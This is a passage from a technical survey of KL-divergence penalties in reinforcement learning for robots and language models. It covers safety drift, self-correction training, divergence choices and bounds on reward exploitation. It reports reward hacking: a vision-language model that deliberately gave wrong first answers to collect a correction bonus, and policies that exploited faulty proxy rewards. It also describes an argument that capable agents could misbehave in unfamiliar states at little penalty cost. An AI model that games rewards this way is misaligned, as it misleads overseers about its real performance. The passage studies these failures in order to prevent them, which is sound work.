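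Suppose a model has two approaches to a request and uses each half the time. The cautious approach is always safe but correct only 20% of the time, while the direct approach is safe 60% of the time and correct 80% of the time. Overall, 80% of the model's answers are safe. With β = 1, the optimal new policy takes the direct approach 65% of the time, and 74% of its answers are safe. With β = 0.1, it almost always takes the direct approach, and the share of safe answers falls to about 60%.

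Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent under the reference model. In the example, this would require both approaches to be equally likely to succeed. The result holds for any positive penalty strength β.

For cases where independence fails, they give a worst-case bound on the drop in safety, the square root of the χ² divergence between the new policy and the reference. (This divergence is the average squared ratio of their probabilities, minus 1.) The bound guarantees little at the settings they used for their own models, where β was 0.0001 or 0.001. With a penalty this weak, the optimal policy uses the most successful approaches almost exclusively. If those made up half of the reference model's behaviour or less, the bound is about 1 or more, which allows safety to fall from 100% to zero.

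The theorem also doesn't cover how training on one kind of request affects answers to another. If the reward is zero for everything except mathematics, the optimal policy does not change on harmful requests. But a real network uses the same parameters for both, so training on mathematics can change its answers to requests that weren't in the training. This makes the measurements more important than the bound.

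Cho and colleagues tested six models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and two trained to imitate worked solutions, comparing each with its starting model on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 24.8 points.

The average combines improvements in some models with declines in others. A mathematics model initially gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest set of prompts, and this fell to 53% or 38%, depending on the training algorithm. A safer general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters got worse on the same set. The table gives the second model's share of harmful answers, with the number of prompts in brackets.

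| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | Mixed requests (1,000) | Hate speech (178) | Controversial topics (40) | Physical safety (100) | Harmful questions (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 16% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 14% | 12% |
| Imitation, OpenThinker | 27.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 35% | 33% |
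| Imitation, s1.1 | 50.3% | 20.2% | 30.0% | 29% | 45% |

The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be sampling noise, so the training did make this model somewhat less safe, though much less so than imitation did. The comparison doesn't show whether the divergence penalty caused that advantage, because the imitation models also learned from different data and none of the reported tests compares values of β.

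### Learning to correct mistakes

The systems so far use the first stage to teach a skill or value that should last. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, whose first stage prepares the model to learn a skill that the second stage would otherwise miss. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction to fix any errors, and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this task improved both answers but did not increase the gain from the first to the second, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then not change it.

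In stage one, Kumar and colleagues reward only the second attempt, y₂, and hold the first attempt close to the original model:

E[ r(y₂) − β₂ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

With a large β₂, the model can't increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to correct that answer. A much weaker penalty also applies to both attempts.

Stage two continues from this policy and rewards both attempts. Its KL penalty still uses the original model as the reference, not the stage-one policy. When the original model tried to correct itself, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The stage-two penalty therefore pulls the model towards the behaviour that stage one changed.

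Kumar and colleagues rely on the new starting point and a bonus to preserve self-correction. The bonus is α · ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ), where α is a positive constant and r(y₁) and r(y₂) are the rewards for the first and second answers. If α is 2 and each right answer is worth 1 point, correcting a wrong answer scores 3 in total, giving two right answers scores 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1.

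| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Both stages | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Stage two only | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Both stages, without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |

Skipping stage one lowered final accuracy by 3 points, or 15 of the 500 test problems. Training without it still produced most of the improvement over the original model.

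With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, so a model could exploit the bonus by getting its first answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues' model did not do this, as its first attempts became more accurate. But Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, saw it happen in a model that answers questions about images and writes both attempts in a single response. They tried a similar reward without a separate first stage. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, give a wrong first answer and then "correct" it.

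The proposed solution, Octopus, also has two stages. Before stage one, the model learns the two-attempt format from 10,000 examples. In stage one, a KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to a reference model, and the training updates exclude the words of that attempt. The reward for a successful correction therefore can't encourage a wrong first answer. Stage two removes the KL penalty, so it has no reference model.

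In place of the penalty, a rule determines which responses the model learns from. The model learns from its first attempt only if both attempts are right or both are wrong. When it corrects a wrong first attempt, training reinforces only the correction.

Ding and colleagues also recombine the first and second halves of eight responses to make 64, then select a balanced set of 16, to provide enough examples of successful correction. The full method averaged 71.7 on seven tests, compared with 62.2 for the original model. The average fell to 69.8 without stage one and to 67.4 without the recombined examples. They did not report a version that kept the KL penalty in stage two, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

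## How should the divergence penalty and its strength be chosen?

The divergence measure and the penalty's weight affect which parts of the first policy remain after the second stage. The systems described so far differ on both. Badrinath and colleagues swapped the two policies in the KL divergence; Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared the states that two policies visit; and Haarnoja and colleagues let the penalty's weight fall to zero.

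### Reverse and forward KL

The divergence in most stage-two objectives, KL(π ‖ π₁), is called reverse KL. Badrinath and colleagues used the other direction, forward KL, which averages over the first policy's actions:

KL(π₁ ‖ π) = Σₐ π₁(a) · log( π₁(a) / π(a) )

Both belong to a family called f-divergences. If u is the ratio π(a)/π₁(a), every member of the family has the form

D_f = Σₐ π₁(a) · f(u)

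where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL uses f(u) = u log u, forward KL uses −log u, and the χ² divergence uses (u − 1)². The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence takes the KL divergence of each policy from the average of the two, then averages the results. It can never exceed log 2, or 0.69.

The first policy took the back corridor with probability 0.665, the main corridor with probability 0.245 and the lobby with probability 0.090. The table compares it with three possible second policies.

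| New policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the lobby (0, 0, 1) | 2.41 | Infinite | 0.54 | 10.11 |
| Never the lobby (0.731, 0.269, 0) | 0.09 | Infinite | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Earlier optimum for β = 1 (0.212, 0.212, 0.576) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 2.94 |

As in the blind corner example, reverse KL rises much more when the policy takes up a rare action than when it drops one. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops any action completely. χ² rises fastest when a rare action becomes common, because it squares the ratio of the new policy's probability to the first policy's. The guarantee on true reward in the next section depends on this property.

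Reverse KL therefore suits a first policy that is valuable for what it avoids, such as driving fast past a blind corner. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulated how the two directions respond to new behaviour. The reference was a bell curve, and the new policy put 5% of its probability in a separate cluster six standard deviations away. Reverse KL rose from 0.04 to 0.75, but forward KL rose only from 0.04 to 0.09. Moving the cluster further away increased reverse KL but barely changed forward KL.

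Forward KL suits a first policy whose value lies in its range of skills. Its optimum for a single decision is

π₂(a) = β · π₁(a) / ( λ − r_main(a) )

where λ is the number, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Less rewarding actions lose probability much more slowly than under exponential tilting. With β = 0.2 and the earlier speed rewards (0, 1, 3), the robot takes the back corridor 4.4% of the time under forward KL, but about twice in a million trips under reverse KL.

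*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that reverse KL prevents collapse, in the sense that every action the first policy might take keeps a probability above zero. A probability of two in a million satisfies that condition, so the guarantee has little practical value. Under forward KL, the policy still concentrates on one action, but at a smaller β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, under forward KL, the total probability of all actions but the best is at most β times their share under the first policy, divided by the smallest reward gap. In the three-route example, the lobby's share reaches 99% when β falls to about 0.35 under reverse KL and to about 0.03 under forward KL.

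### Does forward KL preserve more?

The main experimental case for forward KL is in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models on problems with checkable answers. Such training often makes a model better at answering on its first attempt but less likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts, because it has stopped using some of its old methods. Their reference policy was the starting model, which they had not trained on an auxiliary reward.

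They first collected eight answers to each problem from the starting model. If at least six were correct, the second stage trained on that problem with only the divergence penalty, forward KL, using the starting model's correct answers. On every other problem it trained on the reward alone. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so they could collect these once and did not need to run that model again.

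The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that learned to write database queries on the Bird dataset. The other two tests measure how well it retained its other abilities. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Second stage | Bird, single answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider (other databases), 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
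| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The direction of the KL made almost no difference on Bird, but it mattered on material outside the training set. Reverse KL preserved no more there than training without a penalty, and in mathematics it preserved less.

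The penalties' different weights complicate the comparison. The reverse KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, because weights above 0.02 slowed learning, while the JS penalty in the table had 0.2. Some of the benefit may also come from applying the penalty only to problems the model had mastered. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied both the JS penalty and the reward to every problem, the score for 16 attempts on Bird rose to 76.6, but the single-answer score fell to 57.4.

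The loss of diversity also depends on the model. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved under every method at solving problems when allowed many attempts at each. Its average rose from 65.4 to 67.7 without a penalty, 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL.

Other experiments disagree about which direction is better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for teaching mathematics to a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did much better, but the reference was a rough adjustment of the current policy rather than a separately trained first policy. There, reverse KL forced the model to copy the reference's flaws, whereas forward KL mainly stopped it from discarding plausible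 words.

Increasing β doesn't make a penalty on one direction of KL equivalent to a penalty on the other. In *ARMOR* (2026), a higher weight on reverse KL reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much more slowly. A model can thus stay close to its reference in reverse KL and still lose many of the reference's methods.

### Comparing actions or comparing states

The divergences used so far compare action choices. Two policies whose choices differ little on average can still differ greatly in occupancy, the share of time they spend in each state. For discounted problems, the share for state s is proportional to Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s).

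Suppose a robot's first decision in a 100-step episode is whether to turn into a goods yard. The first policy turns in 1% of the time. The new policy always turns in, then acts exactly as the first policy would there. The turn has a reverse KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The other 99 steps add nothing, so the average is 0.046 nats per step. Yet the robot now spends 99% of its time in places where the first policy spent about 1%. The KL divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is also about 4.6 nats, a hundred times the average per step.

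A robot that turns left with probability 0.65 instead of 0.5 at each of 100 junctions also has a total action divergence of about 4.6. The average divergence per step alone would not distinguish this robot from the previous one, although only the previous one has reached states where its first policy had little training.

Occupancy divergence would show the difference, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues estimated it with a discriminator, and a discriminator of that kind has little data on rarely visited states.

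In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze robot policies that had learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into movements, then trained a small network to choose the noise. When they trained it with soft actor-critic, which had an entropy bonus but no penalty for leaving the usual noise distribution, the chosen noise could drift far from it. This did no visible harm in simulation, but on real robots it was associated with unsafe movements and emergency stops.

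### Estimating the divergence

A language model has too many possible answers for an algorithm to add up the KL over all of them. The algorithm instead estimates it from the answers it samples. If r is the ratio π₁(a)/π(a) for a sampled action, the two usual estimators of reverse KL are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

At the blind corner, the robot keeps its speed with probability 0.1 under the first policy and 0.5 under the new one. When it keeps its speed, K1 is 1.61 and K3 is 0.81. When it brakes, K1 is −0.59 and K3 is 0.21. Both average 0.51 under the new policy, which is the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less in this example.

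An accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. The algorithm can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training makes actions with high estimates less likely. Or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and differentiate it directly. For a single decision, the four combinations have these average effects:

- K1 in the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL, as intended.
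- K1 in the loss gives zero. The changes in log-probability cancel out on average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1.
- K3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL.
- K3 in the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four on language models learning mathematics. They used the starting model as the reference and had not trained it on an auxiliary reward. The table shows their results beside the average pull towards braking in the robot example. A negative number means the penalty pushes the robot further from its first policy.

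| Estimator and position | Pull when the robot keeps speed 50% of the time | Pull at 90% | Result in language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | 4.39 | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the loss | 1.60 | 8.89 | Stable, with lower scores |
| K3 in the reward | 0.60 | −4.49 | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |

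The number is negative because the robot keeps its speed 90% of the time and rarely brakes. K3 is 5.80 when it brakes and 1.31 when it keeps its speed, so subtracting K3 from the reward discourages braking, the action the first policy would have taken.

With β = 0.05, a Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward solved 64.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 61.3% for one trained with K3 in the loss, the version used by the popular training algorithm GRPO. On college biology, which was not part of the training, the scores were 64.7% and 52.5%. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in a shorter test this also beat K3 in the loss alone.

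These results may not contradict Li, Zhou and colleagues, even though K3 in the loss acts much like forward KL. Shah and colleagues measured how often a single answer was correct, not how many problems the model could solve in many attempts. Their K3 term also compared the models only on answers the new model wrote, so it did not rehearse the starting model's own answers.

These calculations assume that the samples come from the current policy, but algorithms often reuse samples from a slightly older one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that each sample's KL term then needs a weight, equal to the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. GRPO leaves out this weight. Shah and colleagues found the same two combinations stable in an experiment with old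 samples, even though none of the four combinations is exact for such samples.

### Fixed weights and divergence targets

The simplest approach is to keep β constant, but experiments conflict on whether it should be high or low. Shah and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 1 and got better results with lower ones. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite with a simulated robot arm. As they raised the initial weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.6, success on familiar tasks rose from 68% to 82% and then 93%.

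The starting points probably explain the difference. Shah and colleagues started the second policy as a copy of the reference, so the penalty could only hold it back or steady it. Poyarkov and colleagues started from a policy weaker than their reference, which had learned from 2,000 demonstrations, so the penalty also helped the robot learn useful behaviour.

The effect of a fixed β also depends on the scale of the main reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so its weight needs careful tuning.

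Engineers can instead set a target divergence, then raise β when the measured divergence is above the target and lower it when it is below. In the three-route example, a target of 0.5 nats gives a β of about 1.24. If the engineers multiplied the speed rewards by 10, β would rise to 12.4 and the robot's behaviour would stay the same. But a target does not distinguish between taking the goods-yard turn and making 100 small changes that add up to the same divergence. It also lets the policy diverge by the full target amount even when doing so gains very little main reward.

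### Weights that adapt to the sample or the teacher

A single penalty weight applies equally to good and bad departures from the first policy. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues instead give each sample its own weight, β₀ − A. Here β₀ is a baseline weight, and the advantage A is the sample's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. They usually limit A to between −β₀ and β₀, so the weight runs from 0 for the best samples to 2β₀ for the worst.

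They tested the method on a model that answers questions about audio, using the starting model as the reference. The trained model answered 76.0% of questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for the same algorithm with a fixed weight of 0.04. Accuracy improved on sounds and speech but fell slightly on music. Halving or doubling the limits on A changed overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With the doubled limits, the weight for the best samples becomes −0.04, which rewards the model for departing from the reference on those samples.

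An image generator also scored higher and produced more varied pictures than one trained with a fixed penalty, although the two methods differed in other ways. Neither reference model had been trained on an auxiliary reward.

This method could be dangerous when the main reward has errors. If the reward mistakenly favours a delivery robot opening its hatch at the wrong door, that action gets a high advantage, so the penalty for it would disappear.

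In *Soft Action Priors*, Centa and Preux adapt the weight to the quality of the first policy, or teacher, in each state. They add ω(s) · log π₁(a|s) to the reward and learn the weight ω(s), which lies between 0 and 1. This term is the part of the KL penalty that favours the teacher's actions, without the entropy bonus. A related term in the loss pulls the new policy towards the teacher. The weight changes according to how well the teacher's log-probability explains errors in the predicted return on the task.

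Centa and Preux tested this in 1,000 randomly generated grid mazes. The teachers had been trained by reinforcement learning on the main task, not an auxiliary one, and some of their advice was then replaced with deliberately bad advice. With perfect teachers, fixed and adaptive weights worked equally well. With bad advice in just three states, the fixed-weight methods did worse than learning without a teacher, while the adaptive methods still did better. The average adaptive weight was 0.30 in those three states and 0.43 elsewhere, so the method reduced the influence of bad advice without removing it. Adaptive weights also beat learning without a teacher on four of five simulated walking robots, whereas the fixed-weight method made no progress on two.

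These weights depend on a teacher's effect on the main reward, which is a problem for the two-stage recipe. A safety teacher that brakes at blind corners delays parcels, so its advice may get little weight where it matters most. Yang and colleagues avoided this by tying their guide's weight to predicted safety costs.

### Letting the penalty fade

Poyarkov and colleagues' robot-arm experiment used forward KL towards the policy trained on demonstrations as the penalty. The penalty's weight stayed at its initial value for 100,000 steps, fell steadily to zero over the next 200,000, and remained there until training ended at a million steps. The unfamiliar tasks changed the scene, the wording of the instruction or the movement required.

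| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning alone, 1 million steps | 75% | 64% |
| Starting from the demonstration policy, no penalty, 1 million steps | 87% | 69% |
| Constant penalty, β = 0.6, 1 million steps | 86% | 75% |
| Fading penalty, starting at β = 0.6, 1 million steps | 93% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, 2 million steps | 92% | 77% |

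The fading penalty roughly halved the training needed. It did better than the constant penalty, though mostly on familiar tasks, and each setting had only one or two training runs. The policy initialised from the demonstration policy succeeded on 51% of tasks with changed movements, compared with 79% for the policy trained with the fading penalty. Copying the first policy's network may have made its movements harder to change than learning from it through a penalty.

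Fading the penalty suited this task, as it suited getting up in robot soccer, because the main reward also favoured the skills learned from the first policy.

### Moving the reference

In long training runs with a fixed reference, the KL term can grow as the policy moves away, until the penalty dominates and progress slows. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) addresses this by replacing the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and the penalty weight was only 0.0001.

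Towards the end of the first run, test scores started to fall. Programming performance dropped sharply when the researchers kept training, but they got further gains by resetting the reference policy and resuming with the same settings. They reset it again in later runs, sometimes while also changing the data, rewards or number of samples. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of past updates, so the results don't show how much the new reference contributed.

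Resetting the reference policy removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original. Suppose the delivery robot trains with β = 2 until it reaches the optimum, then resets the reference to its current policy and repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp( r_main/2 ), so after n rounds the robot has the policy it would have reached in one round with β = 2/n.

| Rounds completed | Share of trips through the lobby | KL from the previous reference | KL from the original first policy |
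| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.06 | 2.05 |

Each round moves the policy only a little, and the four steps add up to only about 0.6 nats. The divergence between the first and last policies is much larger because KL divergences, unlike ordinary distances, can add up to less than the divergence between the endpoints. A reference that gradually follows the policy, such as the moving average in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), can allow the same drift if nothing keeps it close to the original policy.

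*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) keeps such a tie by penalising divergence from both the starting model π₀ and the current policy πₜ, with shares α and 1 − α. Together, these are equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a blend proportional to π₀^α · πₜ^(1−α). If every round reaches its optimum, the policies approach the result of an ordinary penalty of strength αβ towards π₀. With β = 2 and α = 0.5, the robot's lobby share therefore settles at 58%.

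They tested this on a chatbot whose starting model had learned from example answers. A larger language model preferred its answers to those of a chatbot trained the standard way 58.5% of the time. It also earned more reward than the standard chatbot at the same divergence from the starting model, so the improvement did not come just from a weaker penalty.

### The choices side by side

| Choice | What it protects | How it can fail |
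| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | The first policy's habit of avoiding certain actions | Allows old skills to disappear at little cost |
| Forward KL | The first policy's full range of behaviour | Barely reacts to rare new behaviour |
| JS divergence | Some of both | Has a maximum, so a large reward can outweigh any departure |
| χ² divergence | The rarity of actions that the first policy almost never took | A few rare samples can dominate the estimate |
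| Comparing actions | Choices in each state | One inexpensive turn can lead to unfamiliar places |
| Comparing occupancy | The situations the agent gets into | Needs a learned estimate, which may be wrong |
| Fixed β | A constant price for leaving the first policy | Becomes too strong or weak if the reward scale changes |
| Target divergence | A constant overall amount of change | Permits harmful changes within the allowance |
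| Weight based on each sample's reward | Old behaviour wherever new behaviour scores badly | Removes the penalty from successful cheating |
| Weight based on the teacher's usefulness | The new policy, from bad advice | Ignores safety advice that slows the task |
| Decay to zero | Useful behaviour early in training | Leaves safety and style unprotected later |
| Reference resets | The most recent policy, from sudden change | Sets no limit on total drift |
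| Penalties towards both the original and current policies | The original policy, while limiting sudden change | Holds the policy to the original with a weight of only αβ |

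## Does staying close to the first policy prevent reward exploitation?

Penalising divergence from the first policy has stopped several systems from exploiting a faulty main reward, and a mathematical bound shows when it should work. But the bound and nearly all of the experiments use a first policy that can already do the main task to some extent. Staying close to such a policy rules out strange new ways of earning reward. If the first policy has only learned to avoid collisions, staying close to it does little to rule out deliveries that exploit the reward, because it hasn't learned what a legitimate delivery looks like.

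### When staying close guarantees improvement

As Laidlaw and colleagues define it, a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Let r be that correlation, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then for any new policy

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancies, not their action choices.

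Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² of 1. The subtracted term is 0.6, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If training continues until the proxy gain is 1.1 and χ² is 4, the subtracted term grows to 1.2 and the bound drops to −0.125, so the true reward may now be lower than under the reference policy.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise that mean by more often visiting situations where the proxy overstates the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to the remainder's standard deviation multiplied by √χ², which is the term subtracted in the bound. The bound uses occupancy because a policy's return depends on the states and actions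 it visits. It uses χ² because this is the divergence that, together with the standard deviation, limits how far the mean can move.

The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². The bound can therefore be positive only if the new policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This threshold is 60% when r = 0.8 but 95% when r = 0.3, so a weakly correlated proxy leaves very little room for safe improvement.

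The bound also suggests a penalty weight. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²). To use this formula, engineers need to estimate r, for example by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

A positive bound proves that the true reward has risen, but it may be unattainable. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. The bound also does not cover a new policy that does anything the reference policy never does.

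They prove that a penalty on action choices can almost never give a comparable guarantee, because one small change in behaviour can lead to very different states. Language models are a partial exception. Only one sequence of words leads to any given piece of text, so the KL divergence between two models' word choices equals the KL divergence between their occupancies.

### How the penalties performed

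Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings where the proxy was easy to exploit. In the traffic simulator, an automated car rewarded for average speed stopped permanently on the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway could keep moving. A controller of pandemic lockdowns had a reward that left out political consequences, and an insulin controller had one that gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. A chatbot earned reward from a small preference model, while a much larger one stood in for the true reward. A robot in a grid world had to water tomatoes, but all the tomatoes appeared to be watered when it stood in a sprinkler.

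The table gives the true reward, with higher numbers better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Second stage | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
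| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to exploitation in all five settings, and every penalty in the table prevented the collapse. The type of penalty mattered most for insulin. A policy that gave slightly too little insulin each time could stay close to the reference on every dose, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising occupancy prevented the drift and achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought.

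In traffic, even the ordinary KL penalty on actions achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty, a KL penalty on states alone, achieved only about a fifth (−10.24). Avoiding exploitation is therefore much easier than reaching a good policy when the reference policy is mediocre.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best penalty weight required the true reward, which engineers wouldn't normally have. The occupancy penalties, however, worked over a wider range of weights, though not always reliably. In traffic, the KL penalty on states had a good median, but results varied so much between runs that at least one must have gone badly wrong.

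None of the five reference policies had been trained on an auxiliary reward. The traffic policy imitated a model of human driving, the insulin policy imitated a standard insulin controller, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. The chatbot's reference policy had learned from example answers. For the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

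### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

KL divergence has a weakness that χ² does not share: it can stay small even when the new policy makes a very rare output far more likely. Suppose the first policy produces an output once in a billion tries, and the new policy produces it once in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, one-fiftieth of its value when the delivery robot opens its hatch at every door, while the χ² divergence is about 1,000. If the main reward for this output is mistakenly 10,000, the new policy's average reward rises by 10, and the KL penalty with β = 1 subtracts only 0.013.

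The new policy in this example is still far from the optimum. By the tilting formula, the best policy for β = 1 would produce the faulty output almost every time. The engineers would have to raise β to about 480 to reduce its probability to one half. With a penalty that strong, a legitimate reward of 5 points would change the odds between two actions by only 1%, so the robot would learn almost nothing.

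*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the problem arises whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the first policy, meaning the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. A new policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the first policy is arbitrarily close to zero. It only needs to choose outputs with rewards above a very high threshold t a fraction c/t of the time, which raises the average by about c.

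The next table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average by about 10 in this way. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

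With a heavy tail, a policy can gain the same reward with less divergence by using more extreme outputs more rarely. This doesn't reduce the divergence when the tail is light, because those outputs are too improbable under the first policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring KL between occupancies instead of actions doesn't solve the problem.

They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem proves less damage than the name suggests. The average true reward ends up no higher than the first policy's, but it need not fall much, because the new policy behaves as before in all but a tiny share of cases. A nonsensical answer once in a thousand conversations may be tolerable for a chatbot, but a delivery robot that does something bizarre once in a thousand trips could hurt someone.

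Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. The tails of the errors matter in a similar way without a KL penalty. If an algorithm accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold, the accepted outputs get better when the errors have sufficiently light tails and stay mediocre when they have heavy ones.

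### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two models that rate chatbot answers. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot-written texts scores that roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random words were harder to interpret but also consistent with light tails.

They then used an optimisation method to search for texts with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. Random sampling and a short search can't rule out rarer, higher-scoring errors, but they found no sign of the catastrophic case in this model.

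Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem covers only one of many families of high-scoring policies, and that which one training finds depends on the algorithm. The encouraging result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they think is false in practice. They add that capping the reward also avoids the problem.

They are more worried about systems that adjust β to keep the divergence at a target. Once a policy trained this way reaches the target, it can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its other outputs. They expect the second option to yield more reward.

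Capping the reward helps against rare outputs with huge scores, but not against the hatch, which earns the robot an ordinary 5 points.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell raised a separate objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They consider a reference policy that has learned to predict what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. A capable agent could therefore seek out unfamiliar situations and misbehave there while incurring only a small KL penalty. They think current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. As a theoretical alternative, they propose a reference policy that gives little probability to anything the person might not do.

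That argument is about reference policies trained by imitation, but a policy trained on an auxiliary reward can give just as little guidance in states it rarely visited. If it chooses almost at random among ten actions in such a state, the penalty for any choice there is at most about 2.3β, where β is the penalty's weight.

### Does the penalty prevent exploitation or delay it?

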